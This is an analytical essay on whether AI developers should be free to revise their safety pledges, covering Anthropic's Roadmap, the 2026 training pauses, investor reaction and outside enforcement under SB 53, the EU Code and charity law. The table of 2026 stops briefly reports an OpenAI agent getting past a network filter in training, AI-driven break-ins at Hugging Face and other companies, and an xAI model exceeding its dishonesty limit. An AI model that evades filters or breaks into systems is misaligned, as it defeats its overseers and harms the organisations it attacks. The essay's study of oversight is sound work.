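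Anthropic's own commitments are fairly modest. If a model could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will protect it with safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. The company will publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It will also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, though it does not regard the roadmap's dated goals as "hard commitments".

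The gap between Anthropic's promises and its recommendations is widest for AI that could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that neither a state-backed team nor a malicious employee could use it to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security close to RAND's SL4. Anthropic itself promises research on ambitious security measures, close monitoring of its internal work, regular checks on Claude's behaviour and an externally reviewed Risk Report. It could keep all these promises and still be unable to stop a state from stealing the model.

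The policy still requires Anthropic to delay work on "highly capable" models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Amodei says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI, so Anthropic will seldom have such evidence. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, Anthropic must wait until it can match them. This second requirement doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't make the argument.

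A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. This definition may soon matter. After examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff in the autumn of 2026, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI assistance was much of the reason.

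METR's estimate does not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the threshold concerns AI capabilities in general and uses a different baseline. But Anthropic decides how to make the comparison with that baseline. In July it said that the threshold does not apply if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress steady. Its reason is that the threshold should detect progress that feeds on itself, whereas steady progress may continue at the same pace.

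Anthropic gave up the pledge because it feared that if a careful developer paused, careless ones would overtake it. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it acted on a forecast, before competition had made the pledge impossible to keep.

### How the Roadmap has fared

The Roadmap began in February 2026 with eight goals, and Anthropic had closed five of them by 19 October. Anthropic logs every change on the Roadmap page (2026) and keeps the original wording and deadlines in *Previous goals* (2026).

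Anthropic wanted an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its safeguards that matched the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them, and it met this goal almost three months early. It compared an automated system with the outsiders' best entries on eight questions about biological weapons, against each of three generations of its filters. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, whereas the outsiders had weeks or months. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have failed to meet it, though the company judged the result itself and had not yet published the details.

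Three days before the deadline, staff also finished a report on how long to keep customers' data. Anthropic had promised that within six weeks it would either set a further goal or announce that it would not. In May it announced that it would not, saying that it was already working on better rules for data and did not need a public deadline to make progress.

Anthropic postponed a study of how it might work on isolated computer networks from 15 May to 30 September. It moved the resources to a long list of ordinary security improvements, which it thought would do more good. Karnofsky had worried that the old policy led the company to neglect this kind of work, so the delay may have made its models safer. In October Anthropic considered the study "broadly achieved", although it had done little on the physical security that the original goal included.

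The goal of publishing proposals for policymakers was due on 1 July. A week later, Anthropic decided that its Advanced AI Framework met it.

Anthropic retired its alignment goal on 19 October, having met only part of it. The goal concerned Claude's Constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, and one part was to check a sample of training data against it. Staff ran the check, found nothing that other reviews had missed and stopped doing it routinely. Stopping saves effort if the data is sound, but the goal covered only problems that Claude itself could detect, so finding nothing new may also mean that the check was weak. Anthropic had also planned to test its safety arguments thoroughly, for example by seeing whether its methods could catch deliberately misaligned models, but admits it did less of this than intended.

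Anthropic promised to try not to weaken goals merely because it could not meet them. The log is mostly consistent with that promise, though the company chose the goals, set the dates and graded the results. The hardest security work is still to come. Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of its listed security improvements by 1 July 2027, but thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as early as the beginning of that year. Anyone who compares the dates can see this mismatch, which might have forced a pause under the old pledge but does not automatically require any response under the new policy.

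### Revising a pledge and reinterpreting it

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also both loosened and tightened their pledges. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added the escape clause for competition and removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks. Five months later, the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. The two companies had similar technology and much the same published research to go on, so at least one of them probably made the wrong choice about persuasion, unless OpenAI's other policies deal with it just as well.

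A developer that interprets its own pledge may not need to revise it. OpenAI decided that a safeguard linked to its "high" cybersecurity rating did not apply to GPT-5.3-Codex, and xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's published limit on dishonesty, both without first amending their frameworks.

Anthropic's long changelog may make it look less reliable than companies that amend their written commitments less often. Judging developers by their number of amendments would penalise them for admitting that their practice had changed. Comparing what each company did when a safeguard was due would be fairer, but outsiders often cannot tell when one was due.

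### The stops of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed several kinds of work. The entries for August and for the September halt to training come from the companies' own announcements at the time.

| When | What stopped | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
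| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned training run | Until OpenAI had strengthened its controls | The attack on Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic's external cybersecurity tests and some riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Break-ins during Anthropic's tests |
| Late September | OpenAI's other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | No end date announced | An agent in training got past a network filter |
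| 28 September | OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests |
| November | Initial training of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, until January | No incident, according to Amodei |
| November | Anthropic's use of each new frontier model to build its successors | 14 days per model | No incident reported |
| November | Anthropic's general release of new frontier models | Until safeguards catch up | No incident reported |

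No regulator or court ordered any of these stops, and each company could decide when to resume. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Anthropic's November measures, which Amodei announced in his essay of 30 November, fall outside the two situations in which the company's policy requires delay. Anthropic used the freedom to pause that it had spelled out in version 3.1.

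Anthropic worked on safety and security while it waited in November. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. These clusters will still protect the models after training starts, so even a short delay may have lasting benefits. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei described the hold-ups in launching models as "costly delays".

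### Evidence or embarrassment

The most favourable explanation is that these companies stop when they see a good reason to, with or without a pledge. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. In the summer of 2022, a year before it had any scaling policy, Anthropic finished training the first Claude and decided not to release it, though no outside event forced that decision. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei wanted more safety testing and feared starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

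In 2022 Anthropic was a start-up of about 50 people, with no public shareholders and no established product to defend, so its decision that year is weak evidence of what it would do now. More recently, it held back Claude Mythos from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical account of the November announcement, quotes Amodei's estimate that the delay probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

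The less favourable explanation is that developers stop when outsiders are paying attention, and only while stopping does little harm to their interests. The August stops all followed break-ins at other organisations. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion into its systems a week before OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, but KTVU reports that Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. Outsiders cannot check how a developer responds to an incident if they don't know it happened.

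Business also continued during the slowdown. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The Russian magazine Profile, in *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, reports that Amodei acknowledged smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic also decides which projects count as safety work and are therefore exempt from the 14-day wait.

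Tech Trenches also asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the November delay happened, since the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one. But it cites some evidence from Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October, which said that the company had recently chosen to delay training a new base model by more than a month. False statements in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so the company probably did postpone something.

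The prospectus also helps to explain the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes growing pressure from people concerned about safety. More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's offices on the day its shares began trading, and days earlier a coalition had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in October, so these events cannot have caused it, but the summer's break-ins and the criticism that followed could have.

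How much a pause would cost seems to explain more of the record than either account of the companies' motives. Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 safeguards on time, when it could keep selling the protected model. Both companies accepted pauses of several weeks. But Anthropic dropped a pledge that might have required it to pause for several years, and did so before any pause came due. The worked example assumed that a developer free to revise its pledges carries out 30 per cent of well-placed pauses. The true figure may be higher for a six-week pause and lower for a two-year one.

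Anthropic's four-month hold on Mythos is an exception, because it is longer than the usual gap between leading developers. It suggests that a company may accept a large loss when it is convinced of the danger. But Anthropic was in the lead at the time, and nobody has yet seen it hold back a model for that long while a rival was ahead.

### What the share price shows

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November, to close at $106.45. One day's trading is very poor evidence that investors reward caution, but if they do, developers may be less tempted to break their promises than critics suppose.

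Investors who had read the prospectus had known about a delay for a month. The index provider MSCI was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay. Over the preceding weekend, unconfirmed rumours had spread that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, which some investors may have taken as a sign of its technical lead.

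The price was also moving sharply before the announcement. After falling to $73.85 on 25 November, it rose 24 per cent to $91.88 at the last close before the essay appeared, more than it rose on the day of the announcement.

Even a clean measurement of how investors react to a short delay would not show how they would react to a long one. They might welcome a six-week delay because it makes a ruinous accident less likely, and still punish a year-long delay that let a competitor take Anthropic's customers. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Its managers will feel that pressure most when a rival releases a better model, not when the company announces a plan investors already know about.

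### A record that could settle it

Outsiders see developers stop, but they rarely see a developer receive a warning and carry on. Eight stops by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 would be an impressive record if the companies had ten good reasons to stop, but a poor one if they had forty.

More stops after public incidents would do little to show whether a company responds to evidence or to embarrassment, because either kind of company would stop then. Their responses to private warnings should differ. Suppose, for illustration, that a company moved by evidence stops after 60 per cent of serious private warnings, and a company moved by embarrassment after 10 per cent. If each receives five such warnings, the chance of at least three stops is 68 per cent for the first company and about 0.9 per cent for the second, a ratio of about 80 to 1.

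Even a short log of private warnings could be informative if the developer did not choose the entries. Somebody independent would have to record each warning before knowing how managers responded to it. Evaluators inside the companies could do this if they saw enough. Zvi argues that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's Roadmap includes a proposal, due on 15 December 2026, on what access evaluators need and how to protect their independence.

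The log would also have to record how each stop ended. Anthropic has said it will extend its training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. If evaluators had a list of the conditions Anthropic set in November, they could report whether training began because the company had met them or because six weeks had passed. Their report would be most informative if the work was late and a competitor had just released a stronger model.

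## Whether outside enforcers would allow changes for the better

In the worked example, a reviewer who made the right decision 80 per cent of the time often improved on both a fixed pledge and a freely revisable one. Nobody knows how accurate a real reviewer would be, but judging revisions from published documents has proved hard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025, revised in 2026) compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks and found that several promises had become weaker. The companies had not clearly explained why, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the companies had learned something or just wanted more freedom.

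A quick judgement can also differ from a careful one. Williams and Freund write that their first reaction to Anthropic's 2026 revision was rather negative, but that they viewed it more favourably after studying it. If they had held a veto and had to decide within a week, they might have refused a change they later supported on balance.

### How enforcement can block a good change

An enforcer who recognises a good change may still refuse it for fear of blame. People will remember her decision for years if she permits a release that does harm, but if she refuses a harmless one, those who would have benefited will probably never know. Drug regulators face the same problem, since patients harmed by an approved drug are easier to find than patients who died waiting for a drug to be approved.

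In the worked example, wrongly permitting the developer to carry on loses 100 and wrongly refusing loses 40. Suppose the reviewer expects full blame for the first mistake but only a share b of the blame for the second. She will then refuse whenever she puts the chance that the threshold is well placed above

40b/(100 + 40b).

If b is 1, the enforcer refuses a change when the chance that the existing threshold is well placed is above 29 per cent, as the public would want, but if b is one quarter, she refuses above 9 per cent. When the threshold starts with an even chance of being right, there is still a 15 per cent chance that it is well placed after her investigation supports a change, so she refuses every request. The reviewed pledge is then effectively fixed, and its value falls from 39 to 30. Her investigations would have to be right more than 87.5 per cent of the time for her to approve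 any request. Some officials face the opposite pressure, because their government wants investment or fears falling behind another country.

An enforcer may also know too little to judge a proposed change. In July 2025 the experts who had led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice warned about this in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They praised the staff of the European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, but said nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, with higher pay and faster recruitment. A regulator without staff who follow the frontier has to trust the developer's account or refuse changes it does not understand.

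An enforcer can also use a veto to get unrelated concessions. A regulator whose approval a company needs for a better safety test might ask it to keep jobs in the state or drop a lawsuit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* with OpenAI (October 2025) hints at how this could happen. It was part of a review of a charity's restructuring, but its first term keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California, and its preamble emphasizes jobs and tax revenue. OpenAI may have offered this term freely, and it does no obvious harm to safety.

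Such demands can be high enough to prevent the change. Suppose a good change would earn a developer anything from nothing to £40 million, with every amount equally likely, and the enforcer knows only that range. The enforcer would get the most on average by demanding concessions worth £20 million. Half of all good changes would then fail, because they would earn the developer less than the concessions cost.

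The last obstacle arises when many people can each sue to enforce the original terms. A change then needs everyone's agreement, and any one of them can refuse on principle or hold out for a payment. If each of 1,000 people is independently 99.9 per cent likely to agree, the chance that they all do is 37 per cent. With 10,000 people, it is about one in 22,000.

### Bondholders and outdated charities

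Holdouts are a long-standing problem in bond markets. Under the US Trust Indenture Act of 1939, a company that has sold bonds to the public generally cannot reduce what it owes a bondholder without that bondholder's consent. This protects small investors from a majority that is friendly to the company. But if the company is close to bankruptcy, all the bondholders may do better by accepting less, yet each would rather be paid in full while the others accept less.

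Argentina had this problem on a large scale after it defaulted in 2001. Holders of about 93 per cent of the debt eventually exchanged their bonds for new ones worth much less. Some of the rest sued in New York, and the court barred Argentina from paying the holders of the new bonds unless it also paid those who had refused. Argentina defaulted again in 2014 and settled with the main holdouts in 2016.

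Many government bonds now let the holders of a large majority of the debt, often three-quarters by value, change the terms for everyone. This solution is hard to copy for a pledge that protects the public. A bond has a list of holders, and each holder's vote is weighted by how much money she has at stake. Nobody could draw up such a list of the people an AI model might harm, so they need a representative instead.

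Charity law gives outside enforcers a way to change a commitment. A charitable gift can last for centuries and usually has no particular beneficiary who could agree to change it, so a state official represents the public and a court can alter the gift's purpose. In 1861 Francis Jackson of Boston left money to turn public opinion against slavery. By the time the highest court in Massachusetts decided a case about the bequest in 1867, the Thirteenth Amendment had abolished slavery. The court directed the money to related purposes, including the education of former slaves.

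Courts use this power, called *cy-près*, mainly when the original purpose has become impossible, impracticable or unlawful. They usually won't use it just because the money could do more good elsewhere. For example, Beryl Buck left a fortune to benefit Marin County, a rich area north of San Francisco, and her oil shares turned out to be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The foundation in charge asked to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. California's attorney general opposed the request, and in 1986 a court refused it after more than two years of litigation.

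If a court applied the same standard to AI pledges, a developer could probably replace a test that no longer gave usable results, which might happen with METR's time horizon measure above 16 hours. The developer would have more trouble changing a threshold that still worked but was needlessly strict. Two years would also be far too long to wait for a decision about a model that its developer will replace within months.

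### California's rule for amendments

California's SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks without a court's permission. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation when a large developer breaks its own framework. But a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification".

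A developer that wanted to avoid a pause could therefore raise its threshold and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. The statute does not specify which version binds the developer in the meantime, so a cautious one would publish the change before relying on it.

A weak justification is not grounds for California's attorney general to reject the change. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, so the attorney general could sue over a dishonest justification. The developer would have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

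Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. This prevents holdouts, but it also lets an official who is busy, or friendly to the industry, ignore a clear breach. The law partly guards against this by protecting employees who work on serious risks from retaliation if they report violations to the attorney general. Even so, $1 million is a small deterrent when a pause would cost £40 million, unless a court counts each day or each model as a separate violation.

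### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's rules also let developers amend their frameworks without permission. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires a developer that signs it to explain how and why it has changed its framework, and to give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming the change. The developer must also assess the framework at least once a year after putting a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason, such as a serious incident, to think the framework no longer works.

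The European Commission has more power over the content of a framework than California does, because the Code requires a framework to be at least "state-of-the-art" and to keep risks acceptable. If a developer loosened its framework too far, the Commission could decide that it no longer complied with the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, access models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act also allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

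These powers could discourage good changes as well as bad ones, but the Code has some protection against this. Its recitals recognise that a developer may find a more efficient way to achieve equal or better safety. A developer could rely on this to replace a costly safeguard with a cheaper one, but would have to show the AI Office that the new one worked as well. The experts who led the drafting also wanted regular reviews of the Code itself, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases.

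### OpenAI's undertakings and Anthropic's Trust

OpenAI's 2025 undertakings come closer to an approval rule, although the attorneys general mostly receive information. OpenAI's nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes, such as a new mission for the company or the loss of its own power to appoint the company's directors. It must also give advance notice of any material change to the authority of its Safety and Security Committee. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) includes a similar right to notice of significant governance changes.

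Under the California agreement, the attorney general can hire experts to review changes that require 21 days' notice and charge the nonprofit for reasonable costs, which helps with the shortage of technical knowledge. But changes to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework do not require this notice, so the company could raise a threshold without telling the attorney general in advance.

The Safety and Security Committee has more direct power. It can halt a release even if the company's thresholds would allow it, and OpenAI agreed to give it an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, which might include loosening its safety framework. On safety and security questions, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In principle, then, financial pressure should not lead the committee to approve weaker commitments.

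Critics doubt that it works this way in practice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has since emerged from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, reports this testimony but notes that the committee consists of part-time board members, with no public sign of dedicated staff. As of September 2026, Kolter was still the only director on the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's.

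Two delays show that the committee will sometimes refuse a release, but not whether it would approve a well-founded request to loosen a rule, or whether it knows enough to recognise one.

The attorneys general could go to court if OpenAI broke its undertakings. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, has said that her office is "not shy" about doing so, according to an earlier update from Not For Private Gain. California and OpenAI can end their agreement only if both consent in writing, so a good change to its terms depends on an elected official who would take the blame if it went wrong.

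Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no veto over changes to the company's policy, but Stelling and colleagues found that it was the only clear oversight body outside the board of directors at any of the twelve companies they studied. Anthropic set up the Trust with the power to elect some directors, and eventually a majority. Trustees who disliked a revision could elect directors who would reverse it, but probably only after it had taken effect.

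### Broken promises and consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can act against a company whose public statements are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It has used its powers against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course. The company had told customers that it would not share their personal details, but it later changed its privacy policy and applied the new terms to details it had already collected. A 2004 settlement required it to get customers' consent before doing this again.

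A safety framework usually governs future models, so a developer that announces a change before acting on it would be harder to accuse of deception. Customers who had bought a long subscription because of the old pledge would have a stronger complaint. But the FTC would still have to show that the pledge was likely to affect customers' choices, and many of the people at risk from a dangerous model are not the developer's customers.

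The same limits apply to the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force of its own. The FTC could call it deceptive if a company falsely told customers that it had appointed the auditor, but would have little to act on if the company openly withdrew from the accord. Reuters reported the next day, in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, that an FTC official had confirmed an investigation of the industry, but the existence of an investigation is not evidence that any company broke a promise.

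| Enforcer | Whose approval does a looser framework need? | What can the enforcer do? | What if the enforcer does nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general, under SB 53 | Nobody's outside the company | Seek penalties for breaches and misleading statements | Nobody else can seek the penalties |
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Nobody's outside the company | Demand information, impose fines, order a recall | The new framework stays in force |
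| Attorneys general, under OpenAI's undertakings | Not theirs | Sue over broken undertakings | OpenAI's safety committee can still halt a release |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Possibly the committee's | Halt a release | The release goes ahead |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board's, after consulting the Trust | Advise, and elect directors | The board's decision stands |
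| Federal Trade Commission | Nobody's outside the company | Act against deception | A state might use its own consumer law |

None of the public officials in the table has to approve a looser framework in advance. Most of them check whether a developer keeps its current promises or describes them truthfully. Under the present rules, outsiders are therefore more likely to let a bad change through than to block a good one. The risk that they will block good changes arises mainly under proposals such as Amodei's, in which a public agency would set the thresholds.

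### Promises that lawyers write

Enforcement can also lead developers to make weaker promises in the first place. A developer that promises to pause at a 50 per cent success rate may have to pay a penalty, but one that promises to "consider appropriate measures" probably never will. SB 53 lets developers choose the second kind of promise. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose and only requires them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

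Stelling and colleagues, most of whom worked at the research organisation SaferAI, measured how much developers' frameworks commit them to. They scored twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies find, analyse and reduce risks, and assign responsibility for them. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

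Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and Cohere was last with 8. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54, so the companies could have avoided much of the vagueness. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept. Most used language that left pausing to their own discretion.

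Revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind made their promises less definite. In February 2025 xAI said it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August it said only that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind had defined one of its thresholds as a substantial acceleration of AI research, such as a doubling of the rate from 2020 to 2024. In September 2025 it replaced the example and the dates with a reference to "historical rates".

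Both revisions came after the EU published its Code and while SB 53 was before the legislature or awaiting signature, so the companies may have been preparing for enforcement. But Stelling and colleagues did not test that explanation, and most of the frameworks were vague before any law could penalise a breach. Technical uncertainty or a wish for freedom could explain the wording just as well. The scores also measure only what companies wrote, not what they did. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third, though others can check the published scoring for bias.

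Better evidence comes from companies that have written separate documents to comply with the law. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet its statutory duties and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues chose to score the policy because it was the more comprehensive of the two. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 for SB 53 and the EU Code. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. For example, it omits the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level in certain fields. The Preparedness Framework also provides for work with outside testers, while under the new document OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".

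A company has an ordinary reason to separate its legal document from its more ambitious one, since a short legal document is easier to follow and leaves staff free to improve the rest. But the separation also keeps the most demanding promises in the document that is hardest to enforce. It may not hold up in court either. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so an attorney general could argue that the more ambitious document is one too. If that argument succeeded, companies might make that document vaguer as well.

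Some developers could react to review by writing pledges that never require anything, which could cancel out much of its benefit. In the worked example, with even odds that the threshold is right, the reviewed pledge was worth 39 and the freely revisable one 15. A pledge that never requires anything is worth nothing, so review would be better on average only if at least 38 per cent of developers kept their pledges specific.

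The EU Code makes empty pledges harder to write by specifying what a framework must contain. Developers must describe and justify the risk levels they use, say what safeguards each level would need, and estimate when their models will pass the highest level reached so far. Developers can still choose convenient levels, but the AI Office has specific claims to question.

### A law that changed before it applied

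The EU has also provided evidence that people exaggerate the danger of being stuck with a bad rule. Under the original AI Act, many duties on high-risk systems, such as those that help select job applicants, would have applied from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of these duties would have applied, and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

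An EU act is among the harder commitments to change, because any change needs the agreement of the European Parliament and of member states representing a large majority of the population. Yet Parliament and the member states passed this amendment about eight months after the Commission proposed it. During that time, the Commission did not change its computation threshold, although it could have done so largely by itself. How quickly a rule changes seems to depend as much on who wants the change as on the formal procedure.

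The postponement is weaker evidence that enforcers would allow changes for the better. Companies and several governments wanted more time, and the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. The late standards were a good reason for delay, but a legislature that can act quickly for a good reason can also do so under commercial pressure. The same amendment that loosened some rules also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. A safety rule that protected the public but had no organised supporters might be easy to weaken and slow to improve.

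### Ways to let good changes through

The simplest remedy for holdouts is to name one body that can approve changes on everyone's behalf. A developer then knows whom to ask, and no single objector can block a change. But when one body decides, its fear of blame and its demands for concessions matter more. Its mandate should therefore require it to weigh the harm a refusal would do to the public, and forbid it to attach conditions unrelated to safety. It also needs staff who can check the developer's evidence. The developer could pay for them through a fixed fee, so that they would not depend on its goodwill.

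A deadline prevents the body from refusing a change by never answering, but the law must specify what happens if the body misses it. Under American merger rules, companies generally have to wait 30 days after notifying the government of a large deal, and can complete it if the government doesn't act in that time. A safety regulator might do better with the opposite rule, under which a change can't go ahead if the regulator doesn't act by the deadline.

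Suppose the reviewer in the worked example answers only 70 per cent of requests in time, and the threshold has an even chance of being right. The pledge is worth 36.3 on average if silence counts as refusal, but 31.8 if it counts as approval, because the developer then does as it likes whenever the reviewer misses the deadline. If the threshold has a 30 per cent chance of being right, approval by silence is better, at 16.8 against 14.7. A legislature could use refusal by silence for thresholds with a good record and approval by silence for experimental ones. Changes that only tighten a pledge need no waiting period.

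Publishing a regulator's reasons helps with both blame and extraction. If a regulator has to state what benefits it expects to be lost by refusing a change, journalists and customers can see those losses too. A demand that a developer keep jobs in the state would look out of place in a published decision about a virology test. Some of the evidence would have to stay secret, and SB 53 already has a workable rule for that. Developers may redact their published documents to protect security or trade secrets, but they must generally describe and justify what they removed and keep the full text for five years. The same rule could apply to the regulator's decisions.

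Limits on who may sue protect an approved change from repeated challenges, but a limit as strict as California's leaves the public dependent on one official. The US Clean Air Act offers a compromise. Private citizens can sue a polluter, but they usually must give 60 days' notice first, and they cannot bring their own case if the government is already diligently pursuing the violation in court. A similar rule for AI could let citizens act on a breach that an attorney general had ignored. Their suits would have to rest on the current terms of the pledge, so that nobody could use them to restore a threshold that the approving body had properly replaced.
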